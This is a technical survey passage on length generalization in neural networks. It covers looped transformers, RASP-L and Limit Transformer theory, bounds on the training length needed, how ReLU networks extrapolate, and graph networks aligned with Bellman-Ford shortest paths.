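A network can also do more computation by applying the same layers repeatedly before it answers, as the Neural GPU does. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) repeats a small block of transformer layers for a number of rounds that depends on the input's length. For parity, it uses one round per bit. A program can solve the task this way by moving the string one place to the right in each round and flipping the answer if a 1 arrives at the answer's position. For 1101, the bits arrive from the right as 1, 0, 1, 1, and the answer goes through odd, odd, even, odd.

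Training checked only the network's final answer, not these intermediate steps. It did so after 5 rounds for a 5-bit string, 6 rounds for a 6-bit string, and so on. The same block therefore had to work for many different numbers of rounds, which favours a step that can be repeated.

The looped networks were trained on strings of up to 20 bits and were almost perfect on parity at more than 40 bits. On copying and on binary addition with the highest digit first, they were almost perfect at 10 symbols beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers failed. The ordinary transformers were 20 times as deep as the repeated block, so the looped networks' advantage did not come simply from more computation during training. Fan and colleagues report the average over five seeds. Their test sums were random, so they included few long carry chains.

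The designers supplied the number of rounds. They also tried stopping when the network was most confident. This worked well on addition and copying, where the answer stayed the same once the network had found it. On parity the answer did not settle, and choosing the stopping point separately for each string worked less well. Extra rounds would not change the answer of the program described above, because only zeros would arrive after the last bit. The trained network must therefore differ from that program, despite its near-perfect scores.

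| Change to the computation | Task | Longest in training | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad of alternating words (Kraus and colleagues) | Parity | 30 bits | Accurate at 60 bits |
| Scratchpad with signposts (Kraus and colleagues) | Shuffles of five objects | 30 | Accurate to about 1.7 times the training length |
| Scratchpad with named steps (Huang and colleagues) | Dial with six places | 5 steps | Almost perfect at 160 steps |
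| The same with self-training (Huang and colleagues) | Shuffles of five places | 5 steps, then 40 with its own labels | Almost perfect at 160 steps |
| Repeated layers (Fan and colleagues) | Parity | 20 bits | Almost perfect beyond 40 bits |

### The network, the architecture and the training method

A failure on a long string proves something only about the trained network, and even then it doesn't show that the network relied on surface patterns. For example, the transformer that followed steps around a ring had learned to measure the right quantities but couldn't measure them precisely enough.

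Concluding that an architecture cannot solve a task requires an argument that covers all possible weights. The pigeonhole argument about a's and b's does this for machines with a fixed number of states, and the limits of the class TC⁰ do it for shuffles, if the usual conjecture is true. Without such an argument, failed runs show only that training did not find weights that work. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that no weights would solve a task on which an architecture failed. An impossibility argument also applies only to a specified way of computing the answer. The limit on shuffles holds for a single pass through a fixed number of layers, but not once the network can write a scratchpad or repeat its layers.

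We can attribute a failure to the training method when we know that the architecture has weights that solve the task. The tape network's best run at binary addition reached 100%, so the lower scores of other runs with the same settings must come from where training started or ended up. Huang and colleagues' shuffles are an even clearer example. The same one-layer architecture extrapolated poorly after training on 5 steps but reached 160 steps after self-training, so it could represent a solution that training on short chains had not found.

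## Which procedures a transformer can carry over to longer inputs

Even if some set of weights solves a task at every length, training on short inputs may never find it. Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict whether a network will extrapolate on a task before training it. They try to write the procedure as a short program in a small language whose operations match those of a transformer. Later researchers turned this idea into theorems about an idealised learner.

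### RASP and RASP-L

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 as a language for describing what a transformer computes. A RASP program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. Some operations change each item separately, as the small network at each position of a transformer does. Others imitate attention: the program gives every position a key, a query and a value, and specifies a yes-or-no test such as "equal" or "greater than". Each position tests its query against the keys of all positions up to and including its own, then averages the values whose keys pass. If the values are 1, 0, 1, 1 and every key passes, the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

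A RASP program has no loops, like a single pass through a transformer, but a model that generates one token at a time runs the whole program again for each new token.

Some RASP operations are hard for a network to learn. For example, a program may halve a position number, but a transformer might need different position vectors to do this at different lengths. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Ordinary values must be 8-bit integers, so an operation on one value is a table of at most 256 entries, which a network can memorise. Position numbers can grow without limit, but a program can only compare them and step to the next or previous one. Similar restrictions apply to counts of earlier positions.

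RASP-L also lets attention return the smallest or largest selected value instead of the average. Sorting then takes one line, which returns the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one.

Counting from $a$ to $b$ takes a few more lines. The prompt consists of a start marker and the two numbers. After a start marker, 1 and 4, the model should write 1, 2, 3, 4 and an end marker. In words, the program computes the following at each position:

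```
p      = position of the latest start marker
a      = token at position p + 1
b      = token at position p + 2
first  = (current position is p + 2)
last   = (current token equals b) and not first
output = a                   if first
         end marker          if last
         current token + 1   otherwise
```

At the end of the prompt, the current token is 4 and its position is $p+2$, so the program outputs 1. It then adds 1 to the latest token until that token is 4 again, and outputs the end marker. Without the position test, it would stop before writing anything. No line uses the length of the sequence, so the program works however far apart $a$ and $b$ are, as long as the values fit.

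### The conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance on an algorithmic task is likely to extrapolate to longer inputs under three conditions:

- Realizability: a single transformer can produce the right next token at every input length.
- Simplicity: a RASP-L program can express this solution.
- Diversity: the training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that gives different answers outside the training range.

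A RASP-L program that solves the task establishes both realizability and simplicity. Diversity depends on which heuristics a network could learn from the training data. If every training sequence in the counting task had 50 numbers, a network could learn to stop after 50 tokens without comparing the current number with $b$. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers did not extrapolate when all training sequences had the same length.

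They also offer a simple model of training, in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. They compared this account of inductive bias with a rival one, in which networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits. The task was to decide whether 20 bits were all 1s. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so the lowest-degree polynomial ignores them. A one-line RASP-L program can search the whole input for a 0, and it would have to be longer to ignore the last five bits. The trained transformer was right on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. This supports a measure of simplicity designed for transformers, but it is a single example that Zhou and colleagues constructed to distinguish the two accounts.

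### Tasks with and without a short program

Zhou and colleagues' main experiments covered seven tasks. They used learned position vectors, but they packed several examples into each input and shifted them at random. This trained every position vector, which removes one common cause of failure on longer inputs. They trained 20 networks with different seeds in most settings and reported the median exact-match score.

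| Task | RASP-L program found | Longest training inputs | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from $a$ to $b$ | Yes | 60 | Nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | 50% at length 60 |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | Yes | 40 | Perfect at length 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 | Strong at length 50 |
| Copying a string of two symbols | No | Several lengths | Fails |
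| Addition | No | Several lengths | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | Several lengths | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The counting result is impressive but narrower than it looks. The numbers ran from 0 to 154, each with its own token, and short training sequences started anywhere in that range. Training therefore covered every step from $x$ to $x+1$, and only the length of the sequence was new in testing. The range also contains only six sequences of 150 consecutive numbers, so the test at that length had six possible questions.

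The three tasks without a program show what the restrictions exclude. To copy a string in which every symbol is different, the network can find the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it. With only two symbols, the current symbol usually has several earlier occurrences, so the network has to calculate positions. Addition without hints also needs calculated positions to find matching digits. For parity, a program can count the 1s but cannot test whether the count is odd, because it can only compare counts and move them up or down by one.

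RASP-L was designed to leave out operations that seemed hard to learn, so its agreement with these seven results is partly built in. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some restrictions look contrived. A better test is to use RASP-L to decide how to change a task, then check whether the change has the predicted effect.

### Rewriting addition and parity

For addition, index hints were added to let a program find the right digits by matching letters. Zhou and colleagues tested answers written from the units digit upwards and answers written in the usual order. A program exists for each order, but the one for the usual order is much longer because it has to work out where each carry chain ends before writing the first digit.

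With hints, networks extrapolated on random sums whether they wrote the units or the highest digit first. The researchers then tested sums of 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carry chain, like 381 + 619 = 1000 for three digits. Most networks that wrote the units first got all of these sums right once training included numbers of more than 40 digits. Networks that wrote the highest digit first did not extrapolate to these sums at all.

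They then kept the usual order and changed only the training data. They chose the length of the carry chain uniformly, from 0 to the length of the number, and then drew digits that produced it, instead of drawing two random numbers. Networks trained on these sums extrapolated even on the hardest carries. The same procedure was available with both kinds of training data, but random sums also allowed a shortcut that handles only short chains.

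For parity, the network received a letter before each bit and used a scratchpad that listed only the letters before 1s, with the running result between them. If the bits are 00110 and the letters are a to e, it writes "even, c, odd, d, even", using symbols for "even" and "odd". The network can then find the next 1 by matching letters. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, and all of those trained on up to 40 were.

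Some scratchpads did not help networks extrapolate. In one, the network wrote the last digit of the number of 1s before giving the parity. Networks learned the training data faster with it than without a scratchpad, but they did not extrapolate significantly, since they still had to compute the total in one pass. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, writing out how often each symbol occurs made extrapolation worse, even when the researchers scored only the final answer. The conjecture predicted this because the scratchpad needs a more complicated program than the original task.

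These results are good evidence that the language predicts extrapolation, but failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues also cannot say how far a network will extrapolate, or which training data are diverse enough, because finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably infeasible.

### Does the network run the program?

Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological" because it predicts only how a network will perform. They suggest that training picks the shortest program as a possible explanation, but they do not claim that it does and leave the idea for others to test.

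The researchers examined how counting networks respond to input that breaks the pattern. For each training length, they took one network that extrapolated well, gave it a normal prompt followed by random numbers, and looked at its prediction after each one. The counting program would add 1 to the latest number, whatever came before it, and stop if that number was $b$. The networks almost always wrote $a$ first and added 1 afterward. They were less reliable at stopping, and those trained on shorter sequences sometimes missed the end or stopped too early.

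This supports a claim about part of the procedure, because a network that had learned typical sequences would probably fail on random ones. It also suggests that errors on longer counts come from stopping. It does not show how the network finds $b$ or whether its layers divide the work as the program does.

### An idealised learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, filled this gap and proved a version of the conjecture. (This is a different group from the one that studied chains of dial turns and shuffles.)

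Their learner works with transformers that have learned position vectors or none. For each length $n$, it considers transformers with room for $n$ tokens and keeps the set $U_n$ of those that are right on every input of length up to $n/2$. From these it chooses a transformer $T_n$ whose penalty $\mathcal{R}$ is almost as low as possible. If $m_n$ is the lowest value that penalties in $U_n$ can reach or approach, the choice has to satisfy

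$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) - m_n \le \frac{1}{n}$$

The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers, and measures of the size and complexity of the weight matrices. It also includes a term for attention based on position alone:

$$\sum_{l,h}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| p_1^{T} K_{l,h}^{T} Q_{l,h}\, p_j \right|^2$$

where $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K_{l,h}$ and $Q_{l,h}$ produce the keys and queries of head $h$ in layer $l$. This term discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to occur together in training. The learner also considers only transformers in which the effect of position doesn't change when the whole input shifts.

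No single ordinary transformer can represent the solution for every $n$, because its position vectors have a fixed size and can distinguish only a limited number of positions. Huang and colleagues therefore define a Limit Transformer, a mathematical object that accepts inputs of any length. It uses fixed precision for its weights and position vectors and adds a function $\phi$ of the two positions to the usual attention score:

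$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i \cdot k_j + \phi(j,i)$$

The theorem requires the position vectors to repeat with some fixed period. It also requires $\phi$ to depend only on the distance between the positions and to be zero beyond some fixed distance. A Limit Transformer that meets these conditions can tell whether a position is odd or even and can find the previous token, but it cannot jump back by exactly half the length of the input.

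By the theorem, some Limit Transformer of this kind solves the task at every length exactly when the learner meets two conditions. Its penalties stay below some fixed limit, and from some $n$ onwards, every transformer it chooses is right on all inputs of length up to $n$ after being fitted only to inputs up to half that length. The proof also works for other training lengths, as long as they keep growing.

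### Why only finitely many candidates remain

The learner chooses infinitely many transformers, one for each $n$, but if the penalty is limited, they can follow only finitely many procedures. Limiting the penalty limits the number of layers and heads, the precision, and the size and rank of the matrices. The position vectors repeat, so one period describes them all, and $\phi$ needs only a finite list of values for short distances. The penalty does not limit how many entries the network's internal vectors have, but Huang and colleagues describe each network by products of its matrices, and the number of products doesn't depend on the number of entries.

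Each remaining procedure is either right at every length or makes its first mistake at some particular length. Suppose there are four, and three first fail at lengths 12, 35 and 90. Once the learner has seen every input up to length 90, only the correct procedure still fits the data. The same argument works for any finite number of procedures.

This partly answers the quus problem. If the complexity of the rules is limited, Kripke's sceptic eventually has no rule left that matches addition on the tested numbers and departs from it only beyond them. The theorem doesn't establish how much training that takes.

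If no suitable Limit Transformer solves the task, the learner has to choose increasingly complex transformers as $n$ grows. It might still extrapolate from length $n/2$ to length $n$ on some tasks, but it will fail if the test inputs are sufficiently longer than the training inputs.

### Which tasks have a program

To find out which tasks the theorem covers, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a counting language from Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*. A C-RASP program makes statements that are true or false at each position, counts the positions so far at which a statement holds, and adds, subtracts or compares these counts. Transformers can carry out every such program. For matched brackets of one kind, the program checks that

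$$\#\text{open} \ge \#\text{close} \ \text{ at every position}, \qquad \#\text{open} = \#\text{close} \ \text{ at the end}$$

The string (()) passes both tests, while ())( has equal totals but fails at its third symbol, where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Huang and colleagues extended the language with the two kinds of position information that the theorem permits, and proved that a suitable Limit Transformer exists for every program in the extended language.

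The language can express some tasks but not others that look almost the same. A program can check whether a string made only of a's has even length, because it can distinguish odd positions from even ones. But no program can check whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. The language also has no program that decides whether the last symbol other than e is a b, as in "abeee", although a machine with two states can do this at every length by storing whether the latest such symbol was a b.

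A communication argument can show that a task has no Limit Transformer. Suppose Alice has the first $N$ symbols of an input and Bob has the next $N$. If a Limit Transformer meets the theorem's conditions, Alice can send Bob what he needs to compute the network's values on his half in only $C \log N$ bits, where $C$ does not depend on $N$. With $C = 10$ and $N = 1000$, that is about 100 bits. Checking whether two arbitrary halves are identical requires about 1,000 bits if the symbols are binary, so such a network cannot do it at every length. Huang and colleagues use this limit to rule out copying arbitrary strings and adding $n$-digit numbers. The repairs for addition are consistent with this result because hints change the input and coupled positions supply information about columns that these transformers lack.

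Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and chose network settings based on their performance on inputs of up to 100, so they used only lengths 101 to 150 to measure extrapolation. A network got credit for a string only if it was right at every step.

The results on the algorithmic tasks matched the predictions, including the difference between copying with and without repeated strings. Of the 17 regular languages, the researchers found programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. Networks extrapolated on the 13 and failed on the four. A rule that always predicted success would also be right 13 times, so the evidence comes from correctly predicting the four failures. A lucky match is unlikely, since there are 2,380 ways to choose four languages out of 17. Other measures of difficulty,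 such as circuit complexity, predicted the results much less accurately.

### How long do training inputs have to be?

The theorem guarantees extrapolation once the training inputs are long enough, but a practical guarantee requires calculating that length in advance. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no method can calculate it for C-RASP in general.

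They consider a learner with every advantage. It knows an upper limit $c$ on the size of the correct program, sees the right answer for every string up to some length, and can search all programs of size up to $c$. It can be certain of its choice only if the training strings distinguish every pair of programs that differ. The length it needs is therefore

$$f(c) = \max_{P,Q}\ \min\{|w| : P \text{ accepts } w \text{ and } Q \text{ rejects } w\}$$

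where $P$ and $Q$ range over the pairs of programs of size up to $c$ for which such a string $w$ exists.

For each $c$, $f(c)$ is finite, but it grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate. The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues represent the unknowns by how often different letters occur in a string, so that a string with two x's, three y's and five z's represents 2 + 3 = 5. They build a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If someone could calculate $f(c)$, they could decide whether any such equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length, which would contradict Matiyasevich's result. The result about $f(c)$ holds even for programs whose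 counts are nested only two deep, and hence for transformers with two layers and enough precision.

Yang and colleagues also found a class of programs with a computable bound on the training length needed. These programs cannot subtract counts, so they can compare a count with a constant but not with another count. They are equivalent to transformers with fixed precision, and training strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough. Some programs require strings that long. For example, "more than 1,000,000 a's" and "more than 1,000,001 a's" each need only about 20 binary digits for the number, but the shortest string that distinguishes them has 1,000,001 symbols.

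The bounds cover the worst case among all programs of a given size, so they don't show that transformers generally need astronomically long training inputs. The successful tasks in these experiments may be much easier. Earlier work by Chen, Ma and Li found computable bounds for one-layer programs and some two-layer programs. For recognizing strings with more a's than b's, the required training length grows only with the square of the largest constant that the programs may contain.

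*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses program size to explain an apparent failure of the theory. One example is parity restricted to strings with at most 50 a's. A C-RASP program can list the acceptable totals (0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50), so the theory predicts that networks will extrapolate, but they fail to. However, they extrapolate almost perfectly when they only have to check that there are more than $k$ a's.

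The program for bounded parity contains a list that grows in proportion to $k$, the largest total allowed, while the program for the threshold needs only about $\log_2 k$ binary digits. Zetzsche and colleagues proved that, for programs without subtraction and for programs without nested counts, the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program size, improving on a doubly exponential bound. The new bound is therefore exponential in $k$ for bounded parity but polynomial in $k$ for the threshold.

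The improvement comes from writing strings in compressed form. For example, a million a's followed by one b can be written as "a, 1,000,000 times, then b". Zetzsche and colleagues proved that if two programs in these classes differ, they differ on some string with a short description of this kind, so long, repetitive strings can distinguish the candidates. Random strings rarely have such descriptions, so sampling long strings at random may miss the examples that the proof relies on.

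Their explanation for bounded parity fits the experiments but does not fully establish the cause. As they point out, the exponential figure is an upper limit on how many examples the learner needs, so it doesn't prove that parity requires that many. It is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that transformers learned parity only for totals that were common in training, as if each total were a separate case.

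*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) takes the impossibility result as a sign that C-RASP is too broad for useful bounds. It gives bounds for fixed-precision transformers with many layers and leaves open whether some class between those transformers and C-RASP also has manageable bounds.

### Setting the prior

These results help researchers judge how likely extrapolation is before they run a test, which gives them the prior in the likelihood argument. In the earlier illustration, a network passes with probability 0.9 if it has learned the algorithm and 0.3 if it uses heuristics, so a pass raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.43. If the task has a short program and the training data are diverse, a researcher might start at 0.7, and a pass raises that to 0.88. If the task has no program, a pass raises a prior of 0.02 to only 0.06, and it would be sensible to look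 for a shortcut in the test inputs before announcing that the network has learned the algorithm.

The theory also helps to interpret failure. When a task has no program, we would expect this kind of transformer to fail, and a different seed or more short examples will probably not help. Changing the input format, the position encoding or the scratchpad is a better option. When a short program exists, the training data and the stopping rule are more likely causes of failure.

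A program for the task doesn't guarantee a high prior. Addition with hints in the usual order has such a program, but networks trained on random sums failed on long carries. Researchers have to consider the training data as well as the task, and they can rarely check the diversity condition directly.

### From the idealised learner to real training

The learner in Huang and colleagues' theorem sees every input up to half the maximum length. There are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ binary strings of up to 50 symbols, but Zhou and colleagues trained their parity networks on 2.6 million inputs, each packed with several examples. Real training can therefore miss rare cases that the idealised learner would always see, and these gaps can matter, as they did for the networks that failed on long carries.

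Real training also doesn't minimise the theorem's penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary random starting weights tend to keep position-based attention small if the network's vectors have many dimensions, which is a reason to expect real training to have a similar bias. But real networks trained with different seeds can learn different solutions that extrapolate differently, whereas the idealised learner succeeds once its training inputs are long enough, whichever of the nearly simplest transformers it picks.

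The shortest program for a task is not always the one that extrapolates best when a trained network runs it. The one-line RASP-L program for sorting finds the next number with a single attention operation, much like the single-stage networks in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, which extrapolated less well than the two-stage ones. RASP-L assumes that attention can select exactly the right number, but in a trained network some attention weight goes to its neighbours.

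The theorem avoids part of this problem by multiplying every attention score by $\ln n$, where $n$ is the input length. If the right token scores $g$ points above all the others before this change, its share of the attention is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-g}}$$

With $g = 2$, the share is 99.0% for 100 tokens and 99.999% for 100,000. Ordinary transformers don't scale their scores this way, so their attention becomes less exact on long inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotary encoding, which many current language models use. When Zhou and colleagues repeated several of their experiments with rotary encoding, the networks extrapolated less well.

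## Larger numbers and graphs: matching the architecture to the algorithm

When a network receives each number as a single quantity, numbers above the training range make it apply its weights to larger values than it did in training. Its behavior on these numbers depends on the mathematical functions inside it, and researchers can partly predict that behavior.

### What a ReLU network does with larger numbers

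A feedforward network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, applies a simple function to the results and repeats this for a few layers. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which makes the output a series of straight pieces joined at bends.

Suppose such a network learns to square numbers between −1 and 1. Many short straight pieces can follow the curve closely in that range, but after the last bend the output is a single straight line. If that line starts at (1, 1) with a slope of 2, the network's answer for 10 is 19 instead of 100.

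Every ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so its output must become straight eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this happens quickly. Let $v$ be a direction in the space of inputs and $t$ the distance travelled from zero in that direction. For each direction there is a fixed slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h > 0$,

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \epsilon \quad \text{once } t \text{ is of order } \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

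The difference between the network's slope and $\beta_v$ therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. This does not make the network accurate. In the squaring example, its output gets closer to a straight line while its error grows without limit.

The theorem covers two-layer networks in an idealised setting called the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. To check ordinary networks, the researchers trained ReLU networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, using over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. They followed each network's output in 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the training data to about ten times the training range beyond it. In more than 96% of cases, a straight line fitted the output almost perfectly ($R^2$ above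 0.99).

These networks failed outside the training range on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they did learn the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. That function has bends, but it is linear along every ray from the origin.

Linear functions, including addition, are the easiest to extrapolate, but the training data must cover all directions. For a target with $d$ inputs, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved that $2d$ well-chosen examples are enough in the idealised setting. For $a + b$, the four examples (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) would do. With random examples, the network approaches the right function as the number of examples grows, provided that they come from a region extending in every direction from zero. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network trained only on pairs of positive numbers will compute 300 + 450 correctly.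 When the researchers allowed only positive values for some inputs, or fixed one input at 0.1, errors outside the training range were much larger.

Replacing ReLU with another activation function changes how a network extrapolates. Networks that used the S-shaped function tanh extrapolated well when the target was also tanh and the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks that square their values extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because additional layers produce higher powers.

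### Algorithmic alignment

Most algorithms contain at least one nonlinear step, such as taking a minimum or multiplying two inputs. A designer can build that step into the architecture so that the trained parts don't have to learn it. The theory behind this approach began with the question of why some networks need far fewer examples than others to learn inside the training range.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, treat a network as an arrangement of modules, which are small feedforward networks with their own weights. An algorithm $g$ matches the network if there are functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$, one for each of the $n$ modules, that would make the whole network compute $g$. Let $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ be the number of examples a module needs to learn $f_i$ to within error $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. The network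 is algorithmically aligned with $g$, at a cost of $M$ examples, if

$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

A small $M$ means every module has only an easy step to learn. If a network has four modules and the hardest step takes 1,000 examples to learn, $M$ is 4,000.

They then proved that about $M$ examples are enough to learn the whole task, up to constant factors in the error and the failure probability. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another and that each receives correct intermediate answers, which ordinary training does not provide. It also assumes that small changes in a module's inputs cause only small changes in what it learns and outputs.

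In their experiments, all the networks were trained on complete problems and fitted the training data perfectly. One task was to find the difference between the highest and lowest value in a collection of treasures. A single feedforward network scored 9% on new collections, while a network that applies the same module to each treasure and adds up the results scored 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the feedforward network got a perfect score, because it only had to subtract one fixed input from another.

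The second network, Deep Sets, scored only 21% when the task was to find the two treasures farthest apart. It processes each treasure separately and sums the results, and such a sum can't express most relations between two objects, including distance. Networks that apply a module to each pair of treasures scored over 90%.

The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so these scores don't measure extrapolation. Xu and colleagues (2020) propose a stricter condition for extrapolation, called linear algorithmic alignment, which requires the network to compute the right function when every module is replaced by some linear function. A module can approximate a curved step inside the training range, but outside it the module's output continues in a straight line. Xu and colleagues state the general claim as a hypothesis and prove it for one simplified graph task.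 RASP-L plays a similar role for transformers, since a short program also gives the network's parts simple steps to carry out.

### Shortest paths, with and without a minimum

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads, and each edge can have a weight, such as the length of the road. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every node by repeating one step. If $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ using at most $k$ edges, then

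$$d_k(u) = \min_{v \in N(u)} \big[\, d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \,\big]$$

where $N(u)$ contains the neighbours of $u$ and $u$ itself, and $w(v,u)$ is the weight of the edge between them, with $w(u,u) = 0$.

A graph neural network has a similar structure. Each node holds a vector, and in each round a module combines it with the vector of each neighbour and the weight of the connecting edge. The network then merges the results for all neighbours into a new vector. The usual way is to add them, but the designer can also take the minimum:

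$$h_u^{(k)} = \sum_{v \in N(u)} \text{module}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, w(v,u)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_u^{(k)} = \min_{v \in N(u)} \text{module}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, w(v,u)\big)$$

With the minimum, the network runs Bellman-Ford if its module learns to output $h_v + w$, which is linear.

Consider a network that trained on edge weights from 1 to 5 and on paths of at most three edges, so that no distance in training exceeded 15. A new graph has a source S and three other nodes, with weights S–A 8, S–B 10, A–B 1, A–T 10 and B–T 7. Bellman-Ford gives these distances from S:

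| Round | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | not reached |
| 2 | 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 | min(8 + 10, 10 + 7) = 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | min(8 + 10, 9 + 7) = 16 |

Four of the five weights and the final distance to T are larger than any in training. In a network with a built-in minimum, the module must output 9 + 7 = 16 and 8 + 10 = 18, and the minimum then selects 16 exactly. If the module learned addition, it also works on the new weights.

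A network that sums over neighbours has to produce the minimum by adding separate contributions. Suppose each neighbour's contribution is $g(x)$, where $x$ is the distance through that neighbour. When two neighbours offer the same distance $x$, their contributions must add up to $x$, so $g(x)$ has to be $x/2$. But the offers of 18 and 16 then give 17, the average. The network can get closer to the minimum by using several numbers per node and further layers, for example with the approximation

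$$\min(x_1, x_2) \approx -\frac{1}{b}\ln\!\big(e^{-b x_1} + e^{-b x_2}\big)$$

for a large $b$. This requires the modules to learn an exponential and a logarithm. Both are curved, so we would expect a ReLU network's versions of them to be wrong for values beyond the training range.

### Results on graphs and stars

Xu and colleagues (2020) tested these predictions on three tasks. The simplest was to find a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of edges that meet at any one node. They trained networks on graphs with 20 to 30 nodes and tested them on graphs with 50 to 100. Networks that ended by taking a maximum over all nodes extrapolated well after suitable training, while those that ended by summing over the nodes did not.

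The choice of training graphs also mattered. The theorem for this task requires four quantities to vary independently enough across the training graphs: the highest degree, the lowest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. In a cycle, every node has degree 2, so a network trained only on cycles can't distinguish the highest degree from the lowest. As predicted, errors were larger after training on cycles, ladder-shaped graphs or graphs in which every node has degree 4.

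For shortest paths, the training graphs had 20 to 40 nodes and edge weights from 1 to 5, and the test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and weights up to 10. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated better than networks that summed, although the two differed little inside the training range. The minimum networks had high errors when the training graphs had very few or very many edges. However, the researchers used only pairs of nodes whose shortest path had at most three edges, the number of rounds the network ran, so the larger test graphs did not require a longer computation.

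In the remaining task, the network had to predict the velocity of each of three stars a moment later. Gravity depends on the inverse square of the distance, which a ReLU network can't extrapolate. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities did poorly when the stars were closer together or heavier than in training. The researchers then supplied one more vector for each pair of stars,

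$$\frac{m_v\,(x_v - x_u)}{\lVert x_v - x_u\rVert^3}$$

where $m_v$ is the mass of star $v$ and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the two positions. This contains no new information, since the network could calculate it from the original inputs. What remains is to add up these vectors, multiply by a constant and add the old velocity, all of which is linear. With this input, the networks extrapolated much better.

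### When low training error guarantees extrapolation

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, went further and proved that a network with a built-in minimum must run Bellman-Ford if it fits a small set of training graphs well enough. Their simplest network has only five adjustable numbers:

$$h_u = \sigma\Big(c \cdot \min_{v \in N(u)} \sigma\big(p\,d(v) + q\,w(v,u) + r\big) + s\Big)$$

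where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. It carries out a Bellman-Ford step when $cp = cq = 1$ and $cr + s = 0$. Many settings satisfy this, such as $c = 2$, $p = q = 1/2$ and $r = s = 0$. Eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to enforce these conditions approximately. If the network's error at every node of these graphs is below $\epsilon/20$, its answer on any graph that the theorem covers is within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ of the right one, plus or minus $\epsilon$. The graph can have any number of nodes, but its weights must not be negative and their total must stay below a fixed number that the network uses to mark unreached nodes.

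Larger networks have more room for wrong solutions that fit the same graphs. For these, the researchers add a penalty proportional to the number of weights that are not zero. They show that a network with $L$ layers, whose modules have $m$ layers each, can run $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford with

$$mL + mK + K$$

non-zero weights, and that no network with fewer can fit the training graphs accurately. With $L$, $m$ and $K$ all equal to 2, that is ten weights. Any network whose penalised error is close to the minimum must therefore have this sparse structure, and the remaining training graphs determine the values of its weights. A low enough training error then certifies that the network extrapolates, without any test on larger graphs.

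The guarantee depends on training reaching that minimum. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights doesn't suit training by small adjustments, so the researchers penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained networks on two steps of Bellman-Ford, with and without the penalty, and measured the average relative error on graphs with about five edges per node. They also applied each network three times in a row to compute six steps.

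| Nodes in the test graph | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

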